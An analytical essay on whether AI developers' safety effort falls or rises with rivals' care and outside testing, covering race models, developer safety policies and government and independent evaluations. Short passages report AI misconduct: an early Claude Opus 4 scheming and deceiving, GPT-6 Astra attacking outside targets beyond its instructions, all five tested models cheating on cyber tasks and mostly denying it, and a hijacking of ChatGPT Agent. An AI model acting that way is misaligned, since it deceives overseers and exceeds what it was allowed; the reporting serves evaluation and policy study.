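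Publishing delays can also distort paper counts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If outsiders funded one of these topics, a count of papers over the next six months would make the company seem to have abandoned it, even if its staff were working on it as much as before.

Staff numbers can overstate how much new safety research is being done when developers keep their findings secret. Each company may need its own team to work out what a rival already knows, so the industry employs more safety researchers, but some of them repeat one another's work.

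Developers' internal records would be better evidence than papers or job titles. Kahn describes how OpenAI reviewed its teams' compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between. Such requests show what a team wanted to do, including projects that never led to a paper, and refusals show what executives wouldn't support. An auditor could use these records to help determine whether interpretability researchers asked for less after the university started its work, or whether executives refused them more often, and compare both with requests for other topics. Andreoni and Payne similarly separated charities' fundraising from donors' generosity.

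## Do developers take less care when their rivals take more?

Economic theory supports two opposite answers. A developer may take less care because it can free-ride on its rival's work. If the rival publishes a way to make models safer, for example, the developer can use it and cancel its own research. Or the developer may take more care because a careful rival puts it under less pressure to hurry. If it expects the rival to spend two months testing a new model, it can spend two months testing its own without falling behind.

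The two answers differ in the slope of the developer's best response, which is how much its safety effort changes when a rival adds one unit of effort. When one developer responds to one rival, the crowd-out rate is this slope with its sign reversed. In the contributions model, where developers contributed to a common total of safety research, the slope was −0.9. In most models of an AI race the slope is positive, because taking care slows a developer down, and speed matters less when its rival is also slow.

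### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Every team gets 0 if the AI is unsafe. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − e, where e ("enmity") is how much a team minds losing.

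Suppose two teams know each other's skill, one is 0.2 ahead of the other, and e is 0.5. The leader can be almost 0.2 more careful than the laggard and still win. If the laggard raises its safety level by 0.1, the leader can raise its own by 0.1 too, so the slope is 1 and the crowd-out rate is −1.

The laggard also limits how careful the leader can be. If the leader chose 0.5, the laggard could overtake it by choosing just under 0.3, which would give it almost a 30% chance of a payoff of 1. It would do so, because letting the leader win would give it only a 50% chance of a payoff of 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.25. At 0.4, the laggard does equally well either way, and the leader can't go any higher without being overtaken. If e were 1, the limit would be 0.2. If e were below 0.2, the leader could be perfectly safe, because the laggard would rather let it win than overtake it by taking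 less care.

Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can both make a disaster more likely, and that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's skill.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe. If one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and safely, the others slow down too.

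A much simpler race shows why. Suppose two firms have 24 units of resources each. A firm that spends x on speed, against a rival that spends y, wins with probability x/(x + y). Its AGI is then safe with probability (24 − x)/24. If a firm cares only about winning safely, its best response is

x = √(y² + 24y) − y

In equilibrium, each firm spends 8 on speed and 16 on safety. If the rival commits to spending 3 on speed and 21 on safety, the firm's best response is to spend 6 on speed and 18 on safety. The rival adds 5 units of safety and the firm adds 2, so the crowd-out rate is −0.4. The chance that the first AGI is safe rises from 67% to 79%.

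The firm responds this way because it benefits from its safety work only if it wins. When the rival slows down, the firm is more likely to win, so safety becomes more valuable to it and extra speed less valuable.

A selfish firm would commit to only a small slowdown. Cutting its spending on speed from 8 to 7 would raise its chance of winning safely from 33.3% to 33.7%, because its rival would slow down as well, but cutting it to 3 would lower that chance to 29%. In the contributions model, by contrast, a selfish developer would rather commit to doing less for safety than to doing more.

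More firms make the race more dangerous. In the simple race, each firm would spend 9.6 units on speed if there were three firms and 10.7 if there were five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of it from safety to speed.

They also find a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe would cost every firm 150, and AGI has a 50% chance of causing one whoever builds it. A firm that builds it then has an expected payoff of 50 − 75 = −25. If a rival builds it instead, the firm faces the same risk with no chance of the prize, so its expected payoff is −75. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda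 giving much the same explanation, that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

In Dziuda's analysis, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make the AGI safer, because they have enough to pursue both speed and safety. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make the AGI more dangerous. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

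A publicly funded project that puts safety ahead of speed could also make private firms more cautious. One plausible reason is that losing to a careful project is less bad than losing to a careless rival. The simple race model treats every loss as equally bad. In that model, a public project that spent 1 unit on speed would be one more competitor, and each of the two firms would spend 8.3 units instead of 8. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that cautious public entry can help in some environments.

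### When two firms pace each other

Firms in a real race can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm's capabilities are above the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or develop only as fast as the threshold rises.

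Suppose, to use made-up figures, that running at full speed adds 40 percentage points a year to a firm's own profit growth and takes 20 points off its rival's. The safety threshold rises at half of full speed, and both firms are exactly on it. A firm that slows to half speed to stay on the threshold gives up 20 points of growth. If its rival slows down too, the firm gets 10 of those points back, so it loses only 10.

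If being above the threshold carries a constant disaster risk of 15% a year, a firm gains from slowing down only if its rival does too, so each firm does what it expects the other to do. If the risk is below 10%, the firms can't sustain a slowdown. If it is above 20%, a firm gains from slowing down, at least for a while, even if its rival never does.

In other models, restraint is harder to start. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon study a race between states. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, so neither would change course if its rival took more care.

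Outside safety research can encourage restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because it could make the safety threshold rise faster. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed, a firm would lose 10 points by slowing down alone and 5 by slowing down together with its rivals. A risk of 15% would then be enough to rule out a permanent race. This result assumes that the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the risk instead starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, firms can still get stuck in a race even when the threshold rises almost as fast as they can advance.

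Each firm keeps to the pace partly because it expects that cheating would make the other start racing. This threat is weaker if a firm can develop a model in secret for a long time. With the figures above (a disaster risk of 12% a year and future profits discounted at 25% a year), pacing holds only if each firm finds out within about 17 months what the other has built. At a risk of 15% a year, pacing can hold with a delay of up to about four years, because cheating is also more dangerous for the firm that cheats.

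Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency about internal capabilities makes restraint easier, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, each team chooses its safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close behind can only change how much risk it takes. Firms that monitor each other over time can also use the information to catch cheating.

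### How much does racing matter?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three developers. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable, but always uses 5% for safety research.

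When the developers race, they each spend 50% on capabilities, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they instead chose a common share to maximize their joint payoff, they would each spend 0.06%, finish in 69 months and have a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe.

These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the model so that racing developers would choose 50%. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces it, to 3.8%, but the benefit is 21 percentage points rather than 69.

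Gan also examines what happens when only one developer slows down. If it cuts its capabilities share from 50% to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. By Gan's formula, the chance would have fallen to 61% if the rivals hadn't responded, so their response helps, but most of the reduction comes directly from the developer that slowed down.

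The response to a small slowdown can go either way. When one developer slows down, its rivals have a better chance of winning. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But with more than two developers, a month's head start also does more to improve a rival's odds once those odds are closer to even, which is a reason to speed up. Gan shows that rivals slow down only if the winner's prize is large enough compared with what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses:

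| Number of developers | Rivals slow down if the prize is more than |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0 times what each developer keeps anyway |
| 3 | 3 times |
| 4 | 8 times |
| 5 | 15 times |

Gan sets the prize at exactly 3 times, so with three developers, a slight slowdown by one has no effect on the others. With four developers and the same prize, the others would speed up a little. So a race model can predict crowding out as well as crowding in. Nobody has measured the size of the prize.

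In Gan's model, a promise by every developer to slow down wouldn't hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because the firms in their model can respond to a broken promise, while Gan's developers each choose one share for the whole race. Neither model suggests that a promise about something other than speed would be enough. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan therefore predicts that it won't slow the race.

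### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company developing a technology and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

Safe development moved a participant forward 1 step and Unsafe development 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players split the prize.

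But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%. Their scores on a separate test of willingness to take risks also didn't predict their choices.

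Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, this raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 80% for a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

The effect of race position is less clear, and the paper's title overstates the evidence for it. When both participants had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant. It was not significant in a version of the analysis that didn't control for the participant's first choice. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the estimates suggest that a bigger lead went with slightly more Unsafe choices.

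The tendency to copy the opponent fits the idea that care is complementary. But it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both depended on what had happened earlier in the race. The researchers also found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

The experiment couldn't have detected free-riding on an opponent's care. Unlike an AI catastrophe, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so participants gained no protection from an opponent's Safe choices. The experiment also can't show whether people would have been more careful without an opponent, because every participant had one.

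Unlike the participants, a developer also has executives who disagree, customers who may leave and regulators who may step in. It makes decisions over months, while the participants played a short online game. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people take less care when a rival does than of how strongly OpenAI or Google DeepMind would react.

### What developers have promised

Some developers have written down how they would respond to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

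The clause again relies on the weakest-link argument, that a safeguard does less good when criminals can get the same help from another company's model. This makes OpenAI's care fall when a rival's care falls, but the clause doesn't require OpenAI to raise its safeguards when a rival does. The clause may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

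Anthropic used to make a less conditional promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. That promise has a slope of zero because it applies whatever rivals do.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

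Three of the policy's promises now depend on competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines mainly by their ability to automate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead in developing such a model | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
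| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, and to delay development and release until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything |

Under the last two promises, Anthropic does more when its competitors do more. The first promise depends on how close competitors are, as the leader's level of care does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic also lists precautions it plans to take regardless of competitors, and says it may pause in other situations. The policy therefore doesn't allow Anthropic's safeguards to fall to the level of the least careful developer.

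People disagree about how much the change matters. An Anthropic employee's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the post at LessWrong, a discussion forum, called a change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

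Google DeepMind included a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It said its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some precautions do society much less good unless others take them too.

These clauses make developers' care complementary, meaning that it can rise or fall with their rivals' care. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both have strong safeguards, and a third developer releases an equally dangerous model with weak ones. OpenAI could then lower its safeguards to just above the third developer's, if it met its own conditions. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors would no longer apply, because it depends on all of them having strong safeguards. If the third developer later improved its safeguards, OpenAI would lose its reason for lowering its own, and Anthropic's promise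 would apply again.

A developer may not know what its rivals are doing, and safeguards that a rival keeps secret can't trigger a promise to match them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies. It has said it will invest in demonstrating its own safety in ways that others can check, which would help competitors that have made similar promises.

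### Calls to slow down together

Fudenberg and Koh describe how Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for such a slowdown.

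OpenAI later made a more specific proposal, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It argues that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

We would expect these statements from developers that want to slow down only if their rivals do. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a rule for everyone reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety, which explains why a company might ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. But the statements are weak evidence about how developers will behave. A developer gives up little by supporting a common slowdown until one begins, and some critics think that government intervention would mainly protect the companies that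 are already ahead. A common slowdown may also raise antitrust concerns.

The closest thing to a test came in the summer of 2026, when the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks. Anthropic saw no need to slow down. A rival's restraint may not reduce the pressure on Anthropic, the pause may have been too short to matter, or Anthropic may have thought the problem was specific to OpenAI. One pause isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

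### A race to the top?

Anthropic's leaders have long hoped for a "race to the top", in which one developer's higher safety standards push others to raise theirs. Anthropic (2026) describes its scaling policy as an example that other companies might draw on when writing their own. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind with one in May 2024.

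The order of events suggests that Anthropic influenced the others, but governments were also asking for such policies. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. So the other developers might have written theirs without Anthropic's example, though perhaps later or in a different form.

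Copying a policy is also easier than copying the work it describes. A framework takes a few people some months to write, while better security may take hundreds of people and slow everyone else at the company. A fair test of the race to the top is whether a developer's rivals strengthened their actual safeguards sooner than they would have without its example.

Developers may also copy one another's weaker promises. Google DeepMind and OpenAI added their conditions about rivals in early 2025, a year before Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Anthropic may have followed them, or all three may have responded to stronger competition.

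### Where free-riding is more likely

Published research is the easiest safety work to free-ride on. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, spread across the industry after researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind published it. Later developers didn't have to invent the method, though they still had to pay for human raters and adapt it to their own models.

One developer's interest in safety might also let others specialise in speed. In the contributions model, the developer that cared most about safety funded all the safety research, even if it cared only slightly more than its rivals. A similar division of labour could develop if safety-minded customers bought from the most careful company. Its rivals would be left with customers who care mainly about price and performance, so they would have less commercial reason to spend on safety.

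Staff moves could have the same effect. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, moved to Anthropic in May 2024, and John Schulman followed in August. If the researchers who care most about safety gather at one company, fewer people will argue for it at the others. Anthropic's reputation may have reduced safety effort at OpenAI in this way, even if OpenAI's executives never decided to rely on Anthropic's work. But Leike left after a public disagreement with OpenAI's leadership over safety, so some of the staff might have left anyway.

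Developers can free-ride on each other's safety research and still take more care when their rivals do. Suppose a developer delays a model for two months to work on a safety problem, then publishes its solution. A rival could cancel its own project on the same problem and use the two months to test its next model more thoroughly. The rival would do less safety research but take more care, so the crowd-out rate would be positive for research and negative for care.

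Publishing capability research can also slow a race. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, developers publish late and withhold their most valuable findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish. If a developer shares its safety methods but hides its capability research, its rivals can free-ride on its safety work and still have just as much reason to hurry.

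## Does testing by governments and independent evaluators replace developers' own testing?

Governments and independent evaluators don't sell models, so their testing doesn't affect the competition for customers the way a rival's safety effort does. A developer might still test less because it expects an outsider to catch its mistakes, or work harder because an outsider has already found some. In most of the documented cases, outsiders found a fault and the developer fixed it. But developers have more reason to publicise these fixes than to announce that they have dropped a test, so the documented cases may not be representative.

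### Who does the outside testing

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Developers give it their models voluntarily, usually before release, and it publishes many of its findings.

Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. CAISSI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress started asking why. Former officials said the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally,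 which some critics fear will politicise the center's findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

The American government also has a newer testing scheme, which President Trump ordered in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finished designing it by August. It is voluntary and covers only a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

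The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how security agencies test models against a classified benchmark. If a model reaches the threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before any "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive the model. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't depend on developers for money.

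METR, a nonprofit, is the best-known independent evaluator. It is funded by donations and doesn't charge developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

| Tester | Resources | Access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff; roughly $80 million a year | Voluntary, usually before release | Many results, including unfavourable ones |
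| CAISSI | $10 million a year | Voluntary | Has stopped publishing its safety reports |
| American cyber testing scheme | Security agencies' staff; no public budget | Voluntary, up to 30 days before trusted partners | Benchmark and threshold are classified |
| METR | Donations | Voluntary, sometimes including confidential evidence | Reviews, with some evidence withheld |

### Why a developer might test less

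An outside tester can act as a backstop, catching dangerous models that the developer missed. But a weak backstop can leave the world less safe than having no backstop, as the earlier arithmetic showed. Developers would be rash to rely on today's testers to catch what they miss. The American scheme doesn't test whether models deceive or help with biological weapons. The British institute can't stop a release, so the developer still has to decide what to do about anything alarming the institute finds.

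Passing a government test can also protect a developer from blame. If the model later causes a disaster, the developer will look less negligent, in court and in the newspapers, than one that relied only on its own assurances. Once a model has passed, further tests by the developer would do less to protect its reputation, so it has less reason to pay for them. Keeping the benchmark classified makes it hard to train a model to the test, but it also stops the public from seeing how little the test might cover.

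Governments can share the blame for decisions about access as well as for tests. In July 2026 the American government was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that would otherwise have limited access itself may leave that decision to officials. If an approved customer then misuses the model, the developer can point to the government's approval, and the government can say that the developer knew its model best.

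None of this is easy to see in system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. They list the tests a developer ran, so readers can't tell a test it skipped because of outside testing from one it never considered.

The clearest example of a test left to outsiders is the one for nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 system cards that it relies on the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear arsenal, to assess whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic could hardly do this itself, because judging the answers requires secret knowledge. The partnership also gave Anthropic more to do. In 2025 the two built a classifier to identify worrying conversations about nuclear technology, and Anthropic began running it on its chatbot's traffic.

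### What outsiders have found

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025) describes two weaknesses that the American centre found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the weaknesses harmless. The centre's testers then combined the weaknesses with a trick for hijacking the AI agent, and took control of the agent's computer in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, which led to further fixes.

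Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, which works for almost any forbidden question. Anthropic restructured the safeguard instead of patching that one method.

These examples show outside work creating work for a developer, but we can't calculate a crowd-out rate from them because nobody knows how long OpenAI would have kept looking for weaknesses if the government hadn't offered to help. Suppose the government's testers spend 10 weeks and find a fault that takes the developer 6 weeks to fix, but the developer cut its own search by 4 weeks because the testers were coming. Its total effort rises by only 2 weeks, for a crowd-out rate of −0.2, but a public account of the incident would describe only the 6 weeks spent on the fix.

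Outsiders also find faults that developers already know about. In 2025 Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so readily. In its system card, Anthropic attributed most of this to a fault that its own tests had also found, a tendency to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Anthropic fixed the fault but didn't ask Apollo to repeat the tests on the finished model, and relied on its own tests for the final decision.

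Duplicate tests can still be worth paying for. A developer has a commercial interest in finding that its model is safe, so that finding is more believable when an outsider reaches it too. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement because governments also test models, although developers take part in those tests voluntarily.

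Fear of exposure may push developers to make their models safer more than the tests themselves do. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its public release. The testers turned off the software that normally blocks attacks and asked the model only to complete a cybersecurity exercise in a simulated world. The model went beyond its instructions and attacked outside targets through software they depended on, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Anyone considering the model could read these results, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to improve the next one.

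Exposure puts less pressure on a developer when every company does badly. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated. Most of them didn't admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The developer of any of the five could tell customers that switching to another of them wouldn't avoid the problem.

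Because access is voluntary, a developer could also punish a tester for embarrassing it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have done so. The AI Security Institute published unfavourable findings about GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared in December. The institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the model's cyber safeguards disabled, which presumably required OpenAI's help. Even so, a tester may soften its reports to avoid losing access.

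Developers and outside testers also use each other's tools. In 2024 the institute released Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, which some developers have since adopted. The institute ran its GPT-6 Astra simulations with Petri, a free tool that Anthropic created. A developer that adopts a shared tool may cancel its own version, but the tool also makes each test cheaper, so the developer may run more of them.

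### METR's review of Anthropic

Some outside evaluators review a developer's reasoning rather than test its model. Anthropic argued in one of its risk reports that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In October, METR reviewed that argument in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but more because the models weren't yet capable enough than because of its safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

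METR's review could lead Anthropic to do either less safety work or more. Anthropic can tell investors that an independent evaluator agrees the risk is low, which might make more work seem unnecessary. But METR's reason for agreeing will no longer hold as the models improve, and anyone who reads the review can see what Anthropic would need to fix. If Anthropic's next report described better monitoring and gave METR's criticism as the reason, that would be fairly strong evidence of crowding in. However, a developer that asks for a review may already have planned to improve.

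METR could judge the monitoring only because Anthropic showed it confidential examples. A developer that expects criticism can refuse to share such evidence, so the companies with the weakest precautions may receive the least outside scrutiny.

### Do inspections make firms more careful?

Other industries offer better evidence, because governments there sometimes choose at random whom to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied inspections by California's workplace safety agency. It compared 409 inspected workplaces in dangerous industries with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs.

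An inspector visits and then leaves, so the firms themselves must have done most of the work of preventing injuries, which makes this a case of crowding in. Californian inspectors can also order repairs and impose fines, which AI testers mostly can't do, although that may be changing in the United States. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) mentions that on October 9 the government's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

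Inspectors' findings can depend on who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment at 473 plants. The researchers assigned auditors to a random group of the plants, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

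Developers choose their independent evaluators much as the Gujarat factories chose their auditors. METR refuses to charge for evaluations, which removes part of the problem, but a developer can still decline to invite it back. A clearinghouse that paid evaluators and assigned them to developers would be closer to the reform tested in the experiment.

In a second experiment in Gujarat, published by the same four economists in 2018, randomly chosen plants became more than twice as likely to be inspected, but their average pollution didn't fall significantly. Regulators already knew where to find many of the worst polluters, so the extra inspections turned up few extreme cases and led to few costly penalties. Additional AI testers that repeat routine tests and can't impose penalties might achieve equally little.

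Outsiders can also cut back because the company is doing the testing. The American aviation regulator lets aircraft makers' employees certify much of their employer's work on its behalf. New software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the plane's nose down, and it contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that the regulator had delegated too much to Boeing, and that some key officials at the regulator didn't know how powerful the software had become. The case shows that company tests and government tests may not be independent checks. It doesn't show that delegation usually fails, because American flying became extremely safe during decades when delegation was in use. A centre with $10 million a year would have to rely heavily on what developers tell it.

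Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that posting more guards at nuclear sites may make the sites less secure. Each new guard might be a thief or work for one. If one guard in 1,000 is disloyal, the chance of at least one disloyal guard is about 10% with 100 guards and 18% with 200. Guards may also pay less attention when they think someone else is watching, and managers who feel protected may take more risks.

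Sagan supports this with reasoning and historical cases, not measured rates, but his first two points also apply to AI. Every tester that receives a dangerous model with its safeguards turned off is one more place from which it could leak. And if a developer, two governments and METR all test the same model, each may assume the others have checked what it skipped. Agreeing in advance who tests what would help, but the developer would then know exactly which tests it could leave to others.

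### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A test that a product must pass before sale sets a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a minimum can make a product less safe than no rule at all. In the paper's model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist adapts it for customers, for example into a medical chatbot.

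The developer first brings safety up to a level b₀, and the specialist then raises it to b₁. Customers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest version revenue equals b₁, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. If they share the revenue equally, their profits are

developer: 0.5b₁ − b₀²

specialist: 0.5b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)²

Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.5. Suppose the government requires the specialist to sell a product with a level of at least 0.4, a standard the product already meets. The developer can now add nothing, knowing that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.4 by itself. The developer loses a little revenue but saves all its safety costs, so its profit rises slightly. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

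The developer couldn't have done this without the rule, because the specialist would still have added only 0.25 and the developer would have lost half its revenue. In effect, the rule makes the specialist guarantee a level of safety that the developer no longer has to provide. The specialist adds 0.15 more than before and the developer 0.25 less, so the crowd-out rate is 1.67.

| Floor for specialist | Floor for developer | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
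|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 | None | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | None | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1.0 | None | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the rule backfires if the floor is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the developer keeps contributing to safety because it would lose too much revenue by adding nothing. At 0.5 or above, the rule can't make the product less safe, because the companies would have reached 0.5 without it. With a floor of 0.6, the developer can still cut its own effort from 0.25 to 0.05, but the specialist increases its effort by more than that. Above 2, neither company can make the product profitably.

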